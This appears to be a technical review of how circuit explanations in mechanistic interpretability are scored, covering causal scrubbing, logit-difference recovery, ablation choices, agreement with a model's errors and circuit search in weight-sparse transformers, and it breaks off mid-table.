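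Naming the steps doesn't always expose a wrong explanation, however. Suppose a finer hypothesis has one node for x₀, one for x₁ and a third that compares them. Causal scrubbing checks only which inputs are interchangeable at each node, and two inputs share the same x₀ exactly when they share the same 1/x₀. The finer hypothesis would therefore still score 100% even if the network computed 1/x₀ instead of x₀. For the same reason, if two features always occur together in the dataset, a researcher can mistake a detector of one for a detector of the other without lowering the score.

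A perfect model is immune to cancellation but especially vulnerable to trivial explanations. Causal scrubbing explains the loss, and if the loss is zero on every input, the whole calculation is extensionally equivalent to the constant 0. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* lists this among the rewrites that are permitted but unenlightening.

### Comparing losses or comparing outputs

The score allows cancellation because it compares two averages, each measured against the labels. Several readers asked why Redwood didn't compare the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original model's.

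In one hypothetical example, a network has learned to output sin(x). A researcher evaluates it on data where every label is 0 and finds a hypothesis under which the scrubbed output is cos(x). Over a full cycle, both curves have a mean squared error of 0.5, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the scrubbed network computes a different function.

A causal scrubbing author answered that the researcher had asked the wrong question. With labels of 0, the score evaluates an explanation of why the network does as badly as it does, and a cosine does equally badly. To explain why the network produces a sine, the researcher should measure the distance from a sine. The reader objected that nobody studying an opaque network knows in advance that it computes a sine. The distance between the original and scrubbed outputs can be measured without that knowledge.

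Output distance detects the error in both cancellation examples. On the XOR task, the scrubbed output differs from the model's half the time, as often as a shuffled output would, so the explanation recovers 0% instead of 100%. In the sum with the offset, the outputs differ by 1 on average, compared with nearly 6 for shuffled outputs, so the explanation recovers about 83%. That score is reasonable because the hypothesis is wrong only about the smallest term.

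The paper gives two replies. The first is that matching outputs don't prove that an explanation is complete. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a circuit with a single sin(x) reproduces its output exactly but misses two components. The second and more important reply is an objection to having to explain noise, such as random interference between features inside the network. The paper's purpose was to predict whether the mechanism will work on new data, and understanding that interference wouldn't help with this.

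A critic in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* had the same purpose but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if swapping a component changes the outputs, the component was part of the computation, even if the changes average out. On data other than the test data, a rule that contributed nothing might be essential, and a leftover memorised circuit that was harmless might ruin performance.

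The critic has the better argument unless someone has shown that the unexplained part is noise, because average loss can't show this. Unexplained noise should worsen an explanation's score under output distance, but a researcher can report both average loss and output distance and then investigate the gap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that several interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, where there is nothing to explain. Average loss offers little protection in that case, because a network that performs at chance has hardly any performance for a false explanation to reduce.

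### Scoring each input

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, and Redwood's researchers told them they had started doing this. In the sum with the offset, the error changes by 1 on every input, either falling from 2 to 1 or rising from 2 to 3. Averaging the size of these changes, instead of the changes themselves, exposes the false hypothesis.

Per-input loss still misses changes that leave an output equally far from its label. For example, if the label is always 0, a network that outputs sin(x) and a scrubbed version that outputs −sin(x) have the same squared error on every input. Only comparing the outputs would detect the change in sign.

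Averages over inputs can also hide a few severe failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) measures the KL divergence between circuit and model on each input and examines the worst cases. It finds that the published circuit for the indirect object task fails to match the model on a significant fraction of inputs. It also derives how many inputs a researcher must sample to bound a high percentile of the divergence. In the simplest such calculation, a sample of 299 random inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 1%.

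### An adversary who adds detail

Redwood proposed a different fix, crediting the idea largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An adversary adds claims to the hypothesis, and the combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original and the added claims allow it. If the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

This works well on the hash-guessing game. Once the adversary adds that the mode matters, only hard questions can replace hard questions. The scrubbed model answers "I don't know" to all of them, and its average falls from 2.6 to 0.25.

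In the XOR example, the adversary has to choose what to add more carefully. If it adds that the first bit matters, the loss is the model's own 0.5, the same as under the false hypothesis. It has to add only that the first bit matters when the second bit is 1. Scrubbing then leaves the inputs 01 and 11 unchanged, and the model gets both wrong. The other two inputs keep their average error of 0.5, so the loss rises to 0.75.

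No such addition exposes the sum with the offset. The scrubbed output there is never below the correct sum, so the average error is the average output minus the average label. Random swaps within a group of inputs don't change the average output, however finely the adversary divides the groups. A commenter suggested a stronger adversary, who picks the worst permitted replacement instead of a random one. Always taking the last number from an input where it is +1 raises the error from 2 to 3, while a true hypothesis would not be affected. But one of the post's authors expected a worst-case score to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is, and a single rare swap could ruin the score of a nearly correct one.

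Redwood left open a harder problem, in which the adversary may rewrite the network as an equivalent calculation whose steps don't fit the original hypothesis. There is no known way to combine the rewritten calculation with that hypothesis, and ARC had worked on this without success by the time Redwood published in 2022. Redwood also suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation, and expected that people would by default be unable to understand explanations refined in this way.

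## Logit difference recovery and its dependence on the test setup

Most circuit studies use a simpler test than causal scrubbing. They ablate everything outside the circuit and report how much of the logit difference remains. The best-known result is the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their circuit in GPT-2 small. Researchers who made small changes to the test got very different numbers for the same circuit, some above 100%.

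### The circuit behind the 87%

In the indirect object task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. One way to solve the task is to list the names, drop any that appears twice and output the one that remains. The team claims that 26 attention heads do roughly this.

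At the second "John", some of these heads detect that the name has appeared before. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the prompt, where they turn the attention of the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. The team speculates that these make the model's predictions less confident, because confident mistakes incur a high training loss.

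The circuit also contains eight backup name movers. The team found them by ablating all three name movers at once. This reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name instead.

For the main test, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean over prompts that use the same template but three different names, so that no name repeats, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The circuit specifies word positions, so a head that belongs to it at one position still has its output replaced at the others. The team left all the MLP blocks intact in this test, so the score applies only to the attention heads, even though the model can't do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer.

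Let F(C) and F(M) be the average logit differences of circuit C and the full model. F(M) is 3.56 and F(C) is 0.46 (13%) lower, so the circuit recovers 87%. This version of the recovery score uses a logit difference of 0 as its baseline, where neither name is more likely than the other, instead of the logit difference of an empty circuit.

### Three criteria and their odd results

Faithfulness is one of three criteria in the paper. In the formulas, C∖K is the circuit without the nodes in K.

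- Faithfulness: the circuit does the task about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: the circuit contains every node that the model uses for the task, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset K of C.
- Minimality: the circuit contains no irrelevant nodes, so for every node v in C there is some set K of other nodes in C for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

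Completeness is meant to catch explanations that leave out redundant circuits. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel, and either is enough to do the task. An explanation containing only one of them is faithful. But if that circuit is removed from both the model and the explanation, the model can still do the task using the other circuit, while the explanation can't.

The number of subsets doubles with every added node, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Removing random sets of nodes, or whole classes such as the name movers, produced small gaps between circuit and model. When they instead added nodes to K one at a time to widen the gap, they found much larger gaps, up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's logit difference, and it is a coincidence that the faithfulness score is also 87%. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the completeness test, as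 Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It does better on minimality, since for each node there is some K where the node changes the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

The team also tested a cruder circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, an error of about 3%, so it scores better than the full circuit on faithfulness. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads shows more clearly that the cruder circuit is incomplete, but the search for the worst K found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

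In a LessWrong post, Niels and Iván showed that the formulas don't always match their descriptions. In one example, node A does the whole task, and two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel. With zero ablation, removing only one of the pair ruins the output. A alone is faithful, complete and minimal, but so is the circuit with all three nodes, because removing any one of them changes the result. The circuit of A and the −1 node is incomplete, and removing the −1 node makes it complete. If a researcher treats the pair as a single node, the full circuit is no longer minimal, although the network is the same.

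Testing the removal of groups of nodes as well as single nodes would solve the minimality problem, but it requires another search over exponentially many subsets. Completeness has a different flaw. It includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty, so an unfaithful circuit always counts as incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra node.

Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation without a recovery score. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompts, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account of the mechanism more directly than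 the 87% does.

### What the logit difference ignores

A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since e^3.56 ≈ 35. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. But the average probability of the right name was 49%, so about half the probability went to words other than these two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task. The 99.3% and 79.7% figures are compatible if a prompt counts as a failure whenever a third word has the highest logit, although the prompts may also differ.

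The logit difference doesn't depend on the logits of these other words, as the three-word example showed, and it doesn't change when the logits of both names shift by the same amount. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, a circuit that lowers only those two logits, each by 3, still recovers 100% of the logit difference, but the probability of "Mary" falls to about 5%.

On this task, a circuit can score above 100% by omitting the negative name movers, and a score below zero means that it favours the wrong name. Faithfulness depends on how far the score is from the full model's 100%, so a circuit that scores 150% is as unfaithful as one that scores 50%.

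### Six decisions in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues first presented evidence that these scores depend heavily on the test procedure. They describe an ablation test by six decisions, and the table shows how the test behind the 87% score compares on each.

| Decision | Options | Test behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Units of the graph | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, sparse units | Heads |
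| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, another input's activation, noise | Mean |
| Word positions | Treat all alike, or follow those in the circuit | Those in the circuit |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a run on an altered prompt | Damage a normal run |
| Where to intervene | Inside the circuit, or everywhere else | Everywhere else |

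They then varied several of these decisions for the same circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. When the test also followed the circuit's word positions, the median score was well over 100% and the average was close to 150%. This is a problem for the original result because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as edges at particular positions, so this test best matches their claim. Their node test had left in place some connections outside the circuit, such as the direct ones from the heads that track the previous word to the name movers.

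Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Treating all word positions alike also lowered the score. Prompts that begin "When John and Mary" scored higher than those that begin "When Mary and John", with "Mary" as the answer in both.

The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean. An average over only about four prompts reproduced the published 87%. The original experiments probably used so few because of an oversight. The public code divides the requested number of prompts among the templates, and the code for the original experiments, though different, probably did the same. A mean over a few prompts may still contain traces of particular names and push the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas a mean over many prompts mostly just removes information. If this explanation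 is right, part of the missing 13% comes from noise in the ablation rather than from anything missing from the circuit.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other published circuits. One is from a four-layer model that completes Python documentation by choosing the next parameter name. When the circuit's discoverers tested it by ablating nodes without distinguishing word positions, it chose the right name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. The score dropped sharply when the test restricted the circuit to the positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that much of the model's computation for this task happens at other positions.

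The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model gives an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model gives 0%, because the replacement activations always come from an athlete who plays a different sport. The circuit also scores 0% with resampling. Miller and colleagues don't consider this a refutation, since the original study was only meant to find where in the model the recall happens.

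They advise testing a circuit as researchers describe it, with edge ablation if the description lists edges and at specific positions if it lists positions. They think the other decisions often have no correct answer, because the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to do. One reader disagreed, arguing that a sufficiently precise question determines the right ablation. On either view, a recovery percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the procedure that produced it.

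### Testing components or connections

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much the choice between components and edges matters in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their edge-level test keeps only the connections listed in the circuit. Their source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one listed connection. They consider component-level tests standard practice.

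Their task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. After A B C D and some unrelated words, the model sees A B C again and should predict D. They tested a strict core, made up of only the edges that their search had selected in all five of the task's word-frequency conditions. Across the models, this core had an accuracy of 51–99% in the source-level test but only 12–62% in the edge-level test. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where accuracy was about 97% at source level and about 12% at edge level. Most of that 97% therefore depends on connections outside the core. The larger shared core described earlier, with edges selected in at least three of the five conditions, performs well even at edge level.

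Miller and colleagues' edge test gave a higher score than their node test. This is compatible with the result above because recovered logit difference, unlike accuracy, can exceed 100%. Keeping the unlisted connections lowered their logit difference score, which was well above 100%, and raised the accuracy score, which was far below it. In both cases, the coarser test's score includes the effects of connections that nobody claimed were part of the circuit.

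### Averaging first or dividing first

Even after every ablation has been settled, there are two ways to combine the results from different prompts. Consider two made-up prompts:

| | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.05 | 100% or 344% |

The circuit is off by 0.5 on both prompts. Averaging the logit differences and then dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%, while dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives 344%. When a peer reviewer raised this issue, Wang and colleagues replied that the two methods were the same because averaging is linear. Linearity makes the order of operations irrelevant when taking differences, but not when taking ratios, which this score requires.

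On the real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The researchers worried that such a circuit matches the model on average partly because very high scores balance very low ones.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider this variation largely harmless. They studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs, and measured unfaithfulness as how far the recovery score was from 1. To rule out averaging as the cause, they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. Most of the circuits for one sentence template had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20, an error of 2,000%. On that prompt, a 31-edge circuit had an unfaithfulness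 of 0.27, and adding edges raised it to around 80 before it fell again.

These extreme values occurred mostly where the full model gave the two verb forms nearly equal logits, so the score's denominator was close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend averaging before dividing, which gives such prompts less weight. They add that search methods usually rank edges by their average effect over all prompts, so it makes sense to judge the resulting circuit on the average too.

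Their analysis is a good reason not to average percentages, but averaging before dividing lets errors cancel, which is why the circuit in the table gets a perfect score. One could instead average the sizes of the errors, here 0.5, and divide by the model's average of 2.05. This gives an error of 24%, which counts both mistakes and isn't inflated by the second prompt.

Division explains only part of the variation. Wu and colleagues found that when the model's preference is stronger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the minor ones contribute only slightly more. When the preference is weak, the minor edges therefore account for a larger share of the total, and a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share.

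An average can also combine prompts that the model handles differently. Wu and colleagues compared circuits in GPT-2 small across sentence templates and found two groups of templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation, as the copying experiments show, but in at least one case the circuits weren't interchangeable. On one prompt, the full model gave the right verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones, while a circuit found on a prompt from another template gave the wrong forms 22 points more than the right ones.

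### Two scores for a range of sizes

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, calculates two areas from the curve of the recovery score R against k, the share of edges in the circuit:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 R(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - R(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the full model's score of 1, so 0 is best.

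CPR rewards circuits that recover more than 100%, while CMD penalizes them. Suppose that one method's circuits recover 90% at almost every size and another's recover 130%. The second method has the better CPR (about 1.3 versus 0.9), but the first has the better CMD (about 0.1 versus 0.3). A method can raise its CPR by leaving out components that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers, even though the model uses them. CMD is therefore the better measure of how well a method explains the model, while CPR suits finding the components that help with the task.

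Taking the absolute value prevents overshoot at one size from cancelling a shortfall at another, but errors on different prompts can still cancel if R compares averages. The circuit in the two-prompt table would still have a distance of 0.

### The 85% threshold

To choose a single circuit, researchers often take the smallest one that recovers at least 85% of the full model's performance. This threshold is a convention that doesn't follow from the recovery formula, and other studies use different ones. When Wu and colleagues compared circuits between prompts, they generally chose a size at which average unfaithfulness was below 0.2. In one comparison of search methods, Bayat Makou and colleagues required only 50% of the model's accuracy.

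A fixed threshold lets researchers compare the sizes of circuits that reach the same score, but only if they use the same procedure, since the same threshold can be much harder to reach under another one. The circuit of Wang and colleagues passes with 87% when they ablate nodes and average over prompts before computing the score. On the same task, Wu and colleagues ablated edges, found a circuit for each prompt and averaged the unfaithfulness of the individual prompts. This average stayed above 0.2 even with about 6,000 edges, a fifth of the graph.

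A circuit can also pass the threshold while missing important parts of the mechanism. The cruder circuit that Wang and colleagues used for comparison comes within about 3% of the model's logit difference, so it passes easily. But it leaves out the backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail, and the negative heads, which oppose the name movers.

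## High-scoring circuits that reproduce the model poorly

Researchers usually want a high score to show that the circuit behaves like the model on individual prompts, including prompts unlike those used to find it. Several studies have tested this directly and found that many high-scoring circuits do not behave like the model in this way.

### The model's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of circuits and models prompt by prompt. They gave each prompt a fixed list of candidate answers and treated the candidate with the highest logit as the answer. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

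On the indirect object task, the only candidates are the two names. GPT-2 small chose the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. Mistakes are so rare that a circuit which always gave the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time, with an error agreement of 0%. Under mean ablation, most of the circuits came close to that:

| Circuit | Recovery score | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
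|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The first circuit is the one with the published score of 87%. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a different baseline and with means over more prompts. The other three come from automated searches. ACDC removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output, EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. The objective in all three searches was to match the model's whole output distribution, whether the model was right or wrong, so rewarding right answers during the search can't explain the low error agreement.

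With two names to choose from, random guessing would reproduce half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half, so they usually pick the right name where the model picks the wrong one. Edge Pruning's score of 1.486 fits this pattern, since its circuit favours the right name much more strongly than the model does.

The circuit might miss the model's errors only because models often make mistakes on close calls, where the top two candidates have similar logits and a small disturbance can change the answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues looked for a correct answer to pair with each error, with the same gap between the top two logits to within 0.1. They were able to pair 805 of the 884 errors. On these pairs, the circuit found by hand still matched 94.9% of the correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. If ablation merely scrambled close calls, it would have damaged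 both groups about equally.

On other tasks, close calls explain more of the gap. For Llama-3.1 8B on difficult multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all correct answers and 54.9% of errors. Among correct answers that were as close as the errors, it matched only 46.7%, so the gap disappeared. For Gemma-2 2B on easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained at several circuit sizes.

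A circuit for the Python documentation task should explain the model's errors as well as its successes, because the model chooses the wrong parameter name on 35% of prompts. When naming the recipient, the model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts, so one might argue that a circuit for that task only needs to explain the successes. The circuit found by hand for the Python task has a recovery score of 1.017, which looks almost perfect, but it matches only 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors, or about 62% of prompts overall. A circuit that EAP-IG found agrees with the model more often, despite a recovery score of only 0.651. It matches 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of errors, or about 67% of prompts.

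A circuit can have a small gap between the two kinds of agreement and still reproduce the model poorly. When Zhang and colleagues tested the hand-found documentation circuit using resampling instead of mean ablation, the gap shrank from 41 points to 8, mainly because correct agreement fell to 47.2%.

### Repairing the circuit

The obvious remedy is to give errors more weight in the circuit search. In a follow-up experiment on the indirect object task, Zhang and colleagues gave them half of the total weight in ACDC's objective. Average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They also found that adding a constant to the logit of the wrong name can raise error agreement without explaining anything. Any proposed repair therefore has to raise error agreement more than adding a constant does, for the same drop in correct agreement.

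One repair did raise error agreement substantially. Starting from the circuit found by hand, the team searched for extra head outputs, each at a particular word position, that would reproduce the model's errors. They chose 63 and tested them on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. At the same correct agreement, adding a constant to the wrong name's logit gave an error agreement of only 20.4%. Random additions with a matching structure gave between 17% and 41%.

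The improvement is large, but the repair more than triples the size of the original circuit, which has 26 heads, each at one position. The repaired circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement hardly changes. Averages over prompts would have given a researcher little reason to make these additions.

The team then traced how the additions produce the wrong name. Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to". This information changes the signal that the S-inhibition heads use to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. When the team inserted only the changed signal into the original circuit, the circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. When they replaced the object information with that from a prompt that said "snack", the repaired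 circuit returned to the right name on 107 of them.

The original explanation therefore correctly identifies the heads that suppress the repeated name but omits an influence that can weaken the suppression. The case study covers one circuit and one repair, so it doesn't show that missing errors in other circuits have similar causes.

### Ranking two circuits of equal size

The two documentation circuits differ in size and in the units they are made of, so comparing them isn't entirely fair. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by its average KL divergence from the model, where lower is better. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer under resampling ablation. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better score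 gives the model's answer less often.

In the first experiment, the team replaced between one edge and 75% of the edges in a published circuit with the same number of edges from elsewhere in the model. They made these circuits without a search method, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation.

One task, Greater-Than, asks GPT-2 small to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The team counted any later year as a success instead of requiring the model's exact answer. Computed with resampling, the KL score misranked 4.4% of pairs of circuits. With zero ablation, it misranked 53.4%, about as many as choosing at random would. In those pairs, the circuit with the better score did worse on the other prompts by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

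The second experiment used circuits from four automated search methods, each run 30 times per task. On four tasks in pretrained language models, with resampling throughout, the score misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Switching to another score didn't help much. Across all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference misranked 16.4%, and a similar measure based on probabilities misranked 17.6%.

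Geng and colleagues attribute the mismatch between a circuit's high score and its poor reproduction of the model to what they call context distortion. Ablation leaves the circuit's components in place but changes the signals they receive from the rest of the network. A circuit may then score well because its components happen to still work with the replacement signals, even though another circuit is closer to what the model normally does.

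To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error was consistent across both sets of prompts and the answers differed by at least half a percentage point. They restored the model's normal signals on some connections outside the circuits, at the same locations for both members of each pair, and recomputed the scores. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, they only had to restore about 5% of the available groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs to a single component.

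This shows that the ranking depends on the replacement signals, sometimes on very few of them. It is weaker evidence that restoration reveals the true ranking, because the team tried up to 50 random sets of connections for each pair, and a search that long might also overturn many correct rankings. The team also acknowledges that restored signals can give a circuit information it could not have computed itself.

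### Is the yardstick any better?

Calling circuits "misranked" assumes that the other measure is right. But Geng and colleagues based that measure on how often a circuit gives the model's answer under resampling, which is itself an ablation. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently, but it doesn't by itself show which is closer to the mechanism. Another problem is that half of the 100 selected pairs came from tests with resampling. If resampled signals distort the context enough to make the KL score misleading, they may also distort the answers used to decide which circuit is better.

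When both measures use resampling, many of the disagreements are small. The team ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different replacements, so on most tasks one answer changes the score by a third of a percentage point. In the first experiment, the median misranked pair in the pretrained models differed by 1 point, or about three answers out of 300. Some of these pairs would probably change places on new prompts. But 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs differed by at least 5 points, which sampling noise is less likely to explain. Even without sampling noise, KL divergence and the top answer measure different things, since a circuit can shift a lot of probability without changing its answer.

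The most convincing cases come from InterpBench, a set of small models that researchers trained to contain a known circuit, which provides independent evidence about which circuit is right. On one of its tasks, the known circuit gives the model's answer 99.9% of the time under resampling. With zero ablation, 72% of the edited versions of that circuit got a better KL score than the original, although they gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average. With resampling, only 1% of the edited versions got a better score than the original.

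The study makes a strong case against choosing circuits by their scores under zero ablation. For resampling, it supports only the more modest conclusion that a slightly better score is weak evidence that one circuit is closer to the model than another of the same size.

### Deletions that cancel each other out

A search method can make this problem worse because it chooses which components to delete. Suppose four components contribute +6, −4, −2 and +2 to a model's logit difference, for a total of 2. If the search deletes the first three, the remaining component still gives a logit difference of 2. The circuit recovers 100% of the logit difference, although each deleted component's contribution is at least as large in magnitude as the remaining one's.

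The deletions here cancel on a single prompt, whereas the errors in the synthetic graphs cancel across inputs, so checking each prompt separately won't reveal the problem. Deleting the last component from the full model won't reveal it either, because this reduces the logit difference from 2 to 0 and makes the component look essential.

The debate about such deletions in 2026 concerned weight-sparse transformers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the team searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when every other node was fixed at its mean. These circuits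 were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with the same overall loss. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

A researcher who repeated the work on small models of English stories also found small, readable circuits, but then showed that the search could produce misleading ones. In one test, the task was to follow a clause about a man with "is" and a clause about a woman with "when", a rule that no model would learn from stories. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes. The difference in size is some reassurance, but a sound method shouldn't find a small circuit for a task that the model doesn't do.

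Other circuits did a real task differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name to choose the pronoun. In the circuit for that task, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words, which gave the right answer only because the remaining nodes responded to little besides names. Some nodes also changed meaning, such as one that distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

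The clearest failure involved sentences with two people, in which the final pronoun refers to the first person. The researcher ran the search 100 times using only sentences where the two people had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by outputting the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gets 81% of those sentences right, so it can't be relying on that shortcut.

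The problem comes partly from a normalisation step that rescales the model's activations before the output. Removing most of the nodes shrinks the activations, so this step amplifies what is left, and a few nodes with a weak effect can produce a confident answer. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. This is only a partial solution, because it improved performance on the same-gender sentences in the larger model but reduced it in the smaller one.

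These experiments used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI used mean ablation. The researcher acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The conclusion also applies only to the search, and leaves open whether training with sparse weights makes models easier to understand.

OpenAI's paper reports two kinds of evidence for its circuits besides their low loss. The first is that deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damages performance on the task, but as the example with four components shows, a misleading circuit can pass that test too. The second, which is better evidence, is a prediction tested on the full model. In one circuit, an attention head estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the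 full model does this, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The team found that the full model does make this mistake, as do ordinary models of similar ability. Cancelling deletions can't explain that result because nothing was deleted. But the result supports only one circuit, and the team had picked the circuits it studied closely for their apparent simplicity.

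A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The models it tests include those from the critical replication. This result supports sparse training, but it doesn't show that the search for circuits is sound.

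Some of the discussion was about earlier work in which researchers found useful subnetworks in networks with random weights. One reader thought this proved little, because anyone who searches enough random scraps of metal will eventually find a usable screw, and that doesn't make real screws uninformative. This is a fair point about random networks, but it doesn't address the experiment with same-gender sentences, where the search returned a shortcut even though the trained model had a better method.

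Another researcher, who had seen similar problems with a different method, proposed ablating random subsets of the excluded components instead of all of them. If the excluded components don't matter, it should make no difference which of them are present. In the example with four components, deleting only the first gives a logit difference of −4 and deleting only the second gives 6, so the circuit fails this test. A stricter version lets an adversary choose the subset. The adversary must use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise on each prompt and make even a faithful circuit fail.

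### Other versions of the same task

The shortcut for pronouns went unnoticed until the researcher changed the sentences. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made this kind of check systematic in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of the model's edges, and tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

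| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 |
| Only one transfers | 86 |
| Neither transfers | 7 |

One task lists several objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The score fell gradually between these positions, as circuits for neighbouring positions shared more edges and transferred better.

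Rai and colleagues interpret the seven pairs where neither circuit transfers as their strongest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for a single task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only overlap. But all nine pairs of variants for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, which agrees with the earlier finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues that circuits for copying work across prompts even when their edges differ.

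A high score on a mixed set of prompts can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with questions about boxes in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1 8B:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
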